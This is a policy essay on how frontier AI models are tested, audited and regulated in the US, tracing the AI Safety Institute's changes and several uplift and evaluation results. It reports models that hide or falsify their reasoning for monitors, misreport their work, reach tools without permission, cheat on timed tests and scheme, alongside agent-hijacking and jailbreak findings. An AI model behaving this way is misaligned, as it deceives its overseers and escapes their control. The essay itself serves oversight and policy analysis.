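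Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Two other groups could also use a new Claude model without the usual safeguards, either Opus 4 or the smaller Sonnet 4. Graders gave the plans an average of 25 per cent for the internet group, 42 per cent for the Sonnet 4 group and 63 per cent for the Opus 4 group. The margins of error were wide, at plus or minus 11 to 13 percentage points, but the Opus 4 group's average was two and a half times the internet group's, a difference that is hard to dismiss. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious danger and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

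Someone with a good plan must still do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with that work, in a randomised trial of 153 people. It assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

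On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference, but the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than double).

Too few people finished for the trial to settle the matter. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6 to 12 per cent. Active Site had less than a quarter of that number, although its trial was unusually large for a laboratory study of this kind.

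Amodei's forecast has held up well for knowledge. By spring 2025, slightly ahead of his window, a commercial model was outscoring most specialists on practical questions that he had said Google and textbooks could not answer. The forecast had not come true for hands-on skill by the summer of 2025, at least for novices. But the trial that tested this took place at the very start of his window, with models that developers have since far surpassed, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence against the forecast, because he was describing what would happen without safeguards, and the leading companies added them.

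### Why passing does not prove safety

A dangerous model can pass every test if nobody tested for the danger it poses. It can also pass because it rarely fails, and the size of this second problem is easy to calculate.

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone makes a certain kind of request. If the testers make n independent requests, the chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. They want to know how large p could be without making a clean result surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of less than 5 per cent, they solve:

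(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 1,000 test requests without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, an estimate based on what statisticians call the rule of three. A rate just under that limit would produce almost 30,000 dangerous answers if users made ten million such requests. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. The testers would need 30 million requests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in ten million.

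Sending a model millions of automated requests is not enough, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what users will do. Thirty million variations on a few hundred questions are not equivalent to 30 million independent trials. People with bad intentions also don't send typical requests. If one wording in a thousand gets past a safeguard, someone who tries a thousand unrelated wordings has a 63 per cent chance of success.

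Russell gave an example from the game of Go. His research group found that an average player could beat programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. The winning style of play was unusual but legal, and it would give a human opponent no trouble. By any ordinary test the programs had mastered the game, but their makers had not encountered this style in testing because nobody plays that way.

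Models may also behave differently when they are being tested from how they behave in ordinary use.

Other industries reach much lower failure rates than testing alone could establish. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell said at the hearing that nuclear regulators had once required designs with no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, and that the figure was now ten million years. Engineers can't test a reactor for that long, but they can defend the number because they understand the materials and backup systems well enough to calculate how the whole reactor will fail. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, so they depend much more on tests. A regulator that relies on those tests has to plan for models that pass by mistake, which is why Amodei also wanted a way to recall a model.

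### Measuring well enough to regulate

Amodei warned in his written testimony that it was hard to find out everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely, and he added at the hearing that wide release itself created the risk. He told Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the danger, any regulatory system the country set up would be "a rubber stamp". A weak test may even do harm, since an official pass makes customers less careful and gives the developer a result to cite if something later goes wrong.

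Blumenthal was troubled by how much the companies' testers differed in expertise, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Amodei agreed that the level of expertise must be very high, but put more weight on being able to change the tests, because a test that everyone trusted might turn out to be worthless despite its designers' best efforts. He compared AI testing to the first years of flight, when nobody yet knew what made aircraft crash, and wanted rules that could be updated with each new discovery. This is a good argument for keeping the details of tests out of a statute. A law can require qualified testers, require models to pass a test, and let an agency revise that test as methods improve.

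Russell had deeper doubts, writing that nobody had a criterion for systems that threaten humanity's existence or could identify systems that would become such a threat with further development. Nor could a regulator approve a standard design, as it can with some nuclear reactors, because no design was reasonably assured to be safe. On this view, a better biology test does not bring a test for existential risk any closer. Biology testers at least know what harm they are looking for and can check whether a model makes it easier to cause. To test for a system that might escape human control altogether, testers would have to anticipate the methods of something that may plan better than they do.

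Measurement has improved a good deal since 2023, most clearly for misuse. Trials now have comparison groups, and question sets come with scores from human experts. In January 2024 OpenAI published an early trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found a much larger effect 16 months later. The results are not directly comparable because the trials used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that such methods can detect a change when models improve.

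Testers have also made progress on autonomy. In 2023 Amodei mentioned that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was trying to develop tests of whether a system could escape control. Its testing team became a separate organisation, METR, which in March 2025 proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had an even chance of completing a software task that took a person about 50 minutes. The task length that leading models could manage at those odds had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A regulator can set a threshold in these terms, but the measure covers only what a model is able to do, not whether it follows instructions.

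Testers have better tools than they had in 2023 for judging what a model can do, but judging what it is trying to do has become harder because one important method is now less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have read it to catch bad intentions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced models inside the two companies show less of their reasoning, and sometimes hide it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Her account draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources.

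### A company applies its own pass mark

With no legal pass mark, American developers set their own. OpenAI's is in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safety precautions to a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those of the European Union's AI Act, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on compute thresholds set by law. OpenAI can change the standard its own models must meet, and it intends to keep revising the Preparedness Framework.

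On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level led to much stronger protections against misuse and some delay, but did not keep the model off the market. Whether releasing it was prudent depends almost entirely on how well those protections work.

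On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

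The difference between the two decisions makes some sense. A company can put filters and monitoring between a capable model and a malicious user. It is harder to guard against a model that deceives the person it is working for, because that person relies on the model's account of what it did.

Supporters of mandatory tests can take some encouragement from GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers found a problem that did not depend on anyone being hurt, described it in fairly specific terms and stopped a commercial release a few weeks before it was due. So a test of behaviour can produce a result clear enough to act on, even though testing behaviour is a less settled field than testing for dangerous knowledge. The decision also weakens the claim that no company could accept a pass mark.

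OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is poor evidence that companies can do without a legal pass mark. OpenAI chose the tests, the standard and the consequence, and would have broken no federal testing rule by releasing the model anyway. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's verdict, but outsiders cannot work out from it how high the bar was or how far the model fell below it. Judging a model against its predecessor is also risky, because each model in a series could be slightly better than the last and all of them could be unsafe. One visible failure does not show how many dangerous models have passed.

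Another company might not have made the same choice. In August OpenAI paused some of its work on models for safety reasons. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Both may have been right about their own models. But both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. A common legal standard would reduce that risk if it applied to every serious competitor.

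### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers. Deciding not to release a model does not by itself stop a company's staff from using it, and a law that required testing only before release would not cover that use.

This gap has grown more important as developers have found more uses for unreleased models. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. A mathematician at Anthropic used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Some employees want to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones. If the first group prevailed, a test tied to release would apply only to the weaker models,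 and a stricter pass mark would give companies more reason not to release a model.

A test before release, however good, would have come too late to prevent the harm done by one OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model, while still unreleased, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI has not named the model publicly and has since deactivated it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

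Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Jain likewise told reporters that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. OpenAI has acted on this to some extent. It says it paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it isolated its systems better, expanded monitoring and tightened its alignment thresholds. It says it held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The company set and enforced these requirements itself, and they amount to a pass mark for training.

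Amodei's checkpoints would cover part of the gap, because they would take place during training, whether or not the developer meant to release the model. They would need a rule attached, such as a ban on continuing training until the developer has dealt with a dangerous result. A law could also require full testing before staff first use a finished model, especially for writing software or training its successor, where it has access to the company's own systems. California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but set no standard that the models must meet.

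The main objection to earlier testing is that it would burden ordinary research. Developers train many experimental models and discard most of them, and a full biological trial for each would cost far more than it was worth. A sensible rule might require cheap automated tests first, and expensive tests only for models that score highly on the cheap ones.

Testing before internal use cannot remove the risk entirely, because testers have to run a model to test it, and a test of hacking ability gives the model tools and a reason to use them. Fortune reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began isolating its testing environments more strictly to stop models from escaping and breaking into other companies. For the most capable models, the test environment needs its own security standard, which the developer has to meet before testing begins.

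## Giving a government body the job of testing

OpenAI chose, ran and judged the tests that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers. In 2023, the senators wanted a public body to do at least part of that work. Most of their witnesses agreed, but they disagreed about whether Congress should create an agency for it or use an existing one. In November 2023, the Biden administration set up a small institute inside NIST without waiting for Congress to decide. The institute has since changed its name twice and is still the federal government's main tester of AI models.

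### A new agency or an existing one

Blumenthal hoped that a new body would run the tests and audits itself, though he would also have accepted independent outsiders. He also wanted the body to fund research on countermeasures, for instance against a system that resists every attempt to switch it off. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he says that whether it is called an agency, an administration or an office matters less than "its real enforcement power and the resources invested in it".

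Congress can write a law that creates a new agency for testing, gives it the right to demand documents and inspect premises, and lets it pay salaries that attract engineers. But Congress has to pass the law first, and the agency then needs time to hire. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, after more than a year of debate, and the bureau opened a year later. Amodei thought the biological danger might arrive within two to three years, so a similar delay would have taken up most of that time.

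NIST has existed since 1901, employs about 3,400 people and works out how to measure things, from the kilogram to the strength of an encryption method. It regulates almost nobody. This is partly a strength in a tester, because a company that shows NIST a flaw in its model does not risk a fine from NIST, and so may show it more. But a company with something to hide can also refuse to let NIST test its models.

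Congress could change that and keep the work at NIST. In 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed, it passed the National Construction Safety Team Act, which lets NIST investigators enter the site of a building failure and subpoena evidence. NIST's recommendations are not binding, and other authorities decide whether to change the building codes. A similar Act for AI could let NIST examine any frontier model and leave the release decision to a regulator. So Amodei was not necessarily asking for a weak body when he suggested NIST, although NIST was the easiest place to start one without new powers.

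### What a testing body needs

Testers who lack the skill to write new attacks can make a vulnerable model look safe. In January 2025 the institute at NIST published an experiment on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent working for someone else obeys them. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11 per cent of attempts. Specialists from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks, the best of which succeeded in 81 per cent.

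Few people can do this work, and AI companies can pay them several times as much as the government can. Most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025. If each specialist costs about $280,000 a year with benefits and overheads, a budget of $10 million pays for about 35 of them and leaves nothing for computing, laboratory trials or outside experts.

Some tests also need secure premises. The design of nuclear weapons is secret by law, so anyone who writes test questions about it needs a security clearance, and the model has to answer them on a computer system approved for classified information. The results can be sensitive too, because a list of the dangerous tasks a model does well would help a criminal.

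The model itself is the hardest thing for testers to get. To measure its abilities properly, they need a version without the usual safeguards, early enough for the developer to fix any problems they find.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. That agency can buy its cars from a dealer, and a government laboratory can likewise download an open-weight model or pay for access to one on general sale. But an unreleased model exists only on machines its developer controls, so the laboratory needs the developer's agreement or a legal right to access it.

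### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The department put the institute inside NIST and assigned it to write standards for testing models and provide places to test them. The order gave NIST work on AI safety but did not mention an institute.

Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That April, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, became its head of AI safety. The institute started with limited resources. Congress had provided up to $10 million in March. Around the same time, The Washington Post reported that black mould had driven some employees out of their offices at NIST, which housed the institute, and that power cuts threatened experiments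 there.

On 29 August 2024 AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give AISI access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. AISI, in collaboration with the British institute, would also suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements gave AISI a regular channel to the two developers, which nobody in the US government had had a year earlier. They were voluntary and did not make the release of a model conditional on AISI's findings.

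AISI and its British counterpart first used this access to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its capabilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. They also compared it with models already on the market, which shows whether a release adds to existing danger.

In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most research tasks, but better than them at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had specialised software. To test its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the American testers gave it 40 public exercises in breaking into practice systems. It solved 32.5 per cent of them and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent, a difference of one exercise, so the upgrade had not clearly increased the risk of cyberattack. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks,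 which are wordings that trick a model into answering forbidden questions, and most of them got past the safeguards.

The two institutes next tested OpenAI's o1 on the same subjects, except for safeguards. The model solved 18 of the 40 cyberattack exercises (45 per cent), while the best comparison model again solved 14. It solved every exercise that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. This is better evidence of progress than the percentages alone, because a model that was just lucky would probably have failed some of the exercises that the others passed.

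Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. For o1 the dates were 5 and 18 December. The developers could use the findings before release, but customers and Congress could not. Neither institute declared either model safe or unsafe, and with no agreed threshold they had no basis for doing so. For example, testers found that known jailbreaks usually got past the safeguards, but because this was also true of other companies' models, it was not grounds under any existing rule for withholding a model from release.

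### The renaming of 2025

AISI remained in place after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, because the order had not created it. Kelly left in February. In March, Wired reported that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the expected skills, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would no longer face such limits, while CAISI would ensure that commercial systems remained secure.

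The statement came with a more specific list of duties. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. AISI had already been doing this work. CAISI would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden flaws in foreign systems, and oppose what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

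Critics could reasonably call this a retreat. The government had removed "safety" from the name and described earlier safety work as a cover for censorship. The emphasis on demonstrable risks also tends to exclude the danger that most worried Russell and Bengio, a system that escapes human control, because nobody can demonstrate that danger in advance. And a body that lobbies foreign governments on behalf of an industry is in an awkward position when it has to report that one of the industry's products is dangerous.

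Evidence also supported the view that this was a sensible narrowing. Amodei had told the senators to begin with national security, and the government knows things about weapons that companies cannot lawfully find out. AISI had already moved in this direction in November 2024, when it formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. A narrower remit also suits a body with so little money.

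Work over the following months supports the second view better than the first, at least for security. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An intruder who combined them with a hijacking attack could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The voluntary arrangement did what its supporters had promised, but the fix was quick and cheap, and a finding that called for a six-month delay would have been a harder test.

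### Testing Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. CAISI didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek because the company publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could download them and run the models on its own systems.

The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyberattack tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives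 four times as often as the American models did.

These figures are useful to anyone choosing a model, and the gap in resistance to jailbreaks is too wide to be explained by the choice of questions. But Lutnick presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and part of the Commerce Department's job is to promote American business. It is unclear whether the department would have published an equally detailed comparison that an American company had lost. A regular series of reports on American models in the same format would best resolve that doubt, but CAISI did not produce one.

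### More agreements and fewer reports in 2026

CAISI's access improved on 5 May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued, after CAISI renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI policy. CAISI now had arrangements with five of the most important American developers, but not with Meta.

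In April, according to ABC News, the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of CAISI. The centre still had no permanent head in November. It received $10 million a year, the maximum Congress had allowed AISI in 2024, although it now had five companies' models to examine and the models were far more capable. The British institute's budget was about eight times as large.

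In June the centre stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. There was concern at the time that criminals might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the halt. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) said that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical as industries adopted the technology.

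CAISI could leave out results that are too useful to attackers to publish and still release overall scores, or say whether a developer had dealt with the problems it found. The explanation that the reports were paused while the order was being implemented has also grown weaker. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Three months later the reports had not resumed.

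CAISI changed its name again in the autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one seems to have had no purpose beyond the government-wide change of vocabulary.

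CAISSI has continued to publish tools and advice. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. The government chose the subject. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

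Scale withheld the test data so that developers could not train their models on it. That is a good reason for a government to own tests that nobody else has. The partnership also lets a small centre use experts it cannot afford to employ. But Scale writes the test questions, and Meta, whose models a government might want to test, bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025.

Measuring how much a model helps a novice requires a trial with a comparison group, so DualChem's accuracy scores alone are not enough. On 24 November CAISSI published draft guidance on measuring this kind of help, known as uplift, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. The public can read this guidance, but not the results of the government's tests of the latest models.

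### Closer to the White House

Control of the centre has meanwhile been moving out of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says that about six months before October, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to both men in June. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to them. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

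Some people expect the centre to gain from working near the president's advisers. Its staff may get more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has no powers of its own, so it would also help that a warning about a dangerous model would sooner reach someone able to act on it.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, had already argued in June that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight. No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. But outsiders have had no way to check since its reports were halted, and the centre's independence now depends largely on its superiors choosing not to interfere.

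CAISSI may also have competitors. Executive Order 14409 lets the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decide which models fall under the voluntary scheme (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The NSA has money, cleared staff and secure buildings, all of which CAISSI lacks. But the NSA is also much more secretive, so moving the work there would probably make testing stronger while leaving the public knowing less about it.

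### Attempts to put the institute into law

The Commerce Department created the institute by its own decision and can reorganise it the same way. That is why one Secretary could rename it, bring in managers from the White House and lose two directors in four months while asking Congress only for funding.

In April 2024 a group of senators led by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given AISI a basis in statute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July. In September the House science committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar centre at NIST under another name.

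In October more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, urged Congress to pass a law of this kind before the end of the year. Both bills would have kept testing voluntary, so the companies would have gained a stable and expert partner in government without having to give it access to their models. Neither bill reached a vote of the full Senate or House, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

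That September, Blumenthal and Hawley instead proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would place a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories already handle nuclear secrets and run some of the world's largest computers, so it could provide secure premises better than NIST can, but it has less experience of writing standards that an industry will accept. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill or any of the later ones that would give CAISSI new powers.

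A statute confirming CAISI's existence would do some good. It could give the director a fixed term, set a minimum budget and require regular public reports, so that an administration could not silence CAISI without changing the law. But it would not give CAISI any models to test unless it also included a right of access to them.

### If a developer refuses

If a developer finishes a frontier model and decides not to show it to CAISI, the centre can ask again, and officials elsewhere can apply pressure, perhaps by hinting that a company that wants federal contracts should cooperate. But CAISI cannot subpoena the weights, enter the data centre or fine the company. It may never learn what the model can do if the developer keeps it for its own staff. If the developer sells the model, the centre can test the public version like any other customer, but only with the safeguards in place and after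 the public has been exposed to the risk.

A developer can also cooperate only partly, for example by handing over the model three days before launch or supplying an early version that lacks some of the final one's abilities. Testers would then have to choose between a hurried evaluation and none, and the developer could still tell customers that the government had tested its product. A legal right of access would have to specify which version the testers receive, how long they have and what tools they may use.

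If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and warn other parts of the government, but the developer does not have to fix the problem or even reply. Until June 2026 the centre could also have published its findings, which might have worried customers and investors. Publication was the only sanction it could apply by itself, and the White House has withdrawn that power for now.

Companies have reasons to listen to CAISI. It can call on expertise about weapons that they lack, and it finds faults that would embarrass them later. These reasons are strongest when the fault is easy to fix, as it was with ChatGPT Agent, and weakest when the finding threatens a product on which a company has spent billions. The public most needs the company to act in the latter case.

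A developer that releases the model anyway breaks no rule that CAISSI can enforce, though other officials may still have a way to stop it. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). CAISSI, which is part of Lutnick's department, could not have issued the order itself, whatever its tests had found. The order was based on fears about foreign intelligence services and cyberattacks, so it is a poor guide to what the government could do about a model whose dangers did not involve foreigners.

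## Having outsiders audit the developer

CAISI can test a model that a developer hands over, but it cannot inspect the developer. Auditors do that by reading the company's records and questioning its staff. Six leading developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but no federal law requires them to.

### Three jobs with one name

People use "audit" for at least three jobs. An outsider may test the model, as CAISI does. An outsider may review the developer's own tests, asking whether the questions were hard enough and whether the results support the company's conclusion. Or an outsider may check whether the company complies with its published safety rules.

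A developer can pass a compliance audit and still be careless. Suppose its rules promise to test each model's hacking ability before release, and it always does, but the test is far too easy. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but someone reviewing the test itself would object.

In 2023 Altman wanted independent experts to check whether a model met set thresholds, so his audit was mainly a test of the model. Amodei and Blumenthal paired auditing with testing, and they also seem to have meant mostly audits of the model. Bengio came closest to proposing a review of the developer's tests, since his auditors would have checked the developer's safety analysis.

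None of the four focused on compliance with published rules, probably because hardly any existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies only later that year. Now that states have begun to make such rules compulsory, lawmakers are proposing audits to check compliance with them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Russell offered financial auditing as a model of third-party checking that people can trust. It has advantages that AI auditing lacks, including accounting rules that most of the profession accepts and a penalty for failing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally refuses a listed company's accounts if the auditor has given an adverse opinion.

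A well-known weakness of outside auditing is that the company pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work there. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron's managers. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years in which Andersen had approved its accounts. Enron went bankrupt a month later.

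Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent board members and created a public body to inspect the auditors. This helped, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 the inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They pick riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

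An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on how payment affects auditors. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan wrote in 2013 that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and that the factories cut their pollution.

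The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions, so auditors of AI companies have more room to give a client the benefit of the doubt. That makes it more important who pays them. A government could collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the auditors itself, but neither the White House nor the main House bill has adopted this arrangement.

### Access, expertise and the report

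An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers has "black-box" access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor with only this access misses a good deal. One who can also retrain the model or study its internal workings can look for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. Documents and interviews also matter, because an auditor cannot tell from the model alone whether the company discarded an unfavourable test.

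Auditing an AI developer takes two kinds of skill that seldom go together. Machine-learning researchers know how a test can underestimate a model, while professional auditors know how to sample records and notice when a manager is steering them away from something. AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent of the exams and licence required of accountants, so a company can hire almost anyone and call the result an external audit.

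An audit report that goes only to the developer can help an honest company improve, but it won't restrain a reckless one. If it also goes to a regulator, officials can act on it, provided they have the power. Customers and investors can judge for themselves only if the developer or auditor publishes it, usually after removing trade secrets and anything useful to an attacker.

### What outside evaluators have found

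METR, the non-profit that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025. It found that o3 tried to cheat in 1 to 2 per cent of attempts, for example by tampering with the clock that timed its program. METR warned that its testing was quick and its access limited. OpenAI's researchers had already described similar cheating by the company's models, so METR's contribution was to measure how often o3 did it and publish the result.

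For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI gave METR more information, including the model's written reasoning and answers to a checklist about its training. This let METR rule out some explanations. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot know how the report would have differed without it.

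Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version, either to the public or to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour in its own tests and says it largely fixed it before release. Apollo's published findings covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the final one was better.

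METR came closer to reviewing a developer's reasoning in October 2025, when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR saw material that Anthropic kept out of the public version. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the report's arguments. The review is a useful model for an audit, although it came five months after Opus 4's release and at Anthropic's invitation.

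In these cases the evaluators mostly confirmed or refined what the developer already knew. The clearest example of an outsider finding something new still comes from government, where CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But confirmation is useful too, because a company finds it harder to play down a problem that someone else has described in public.

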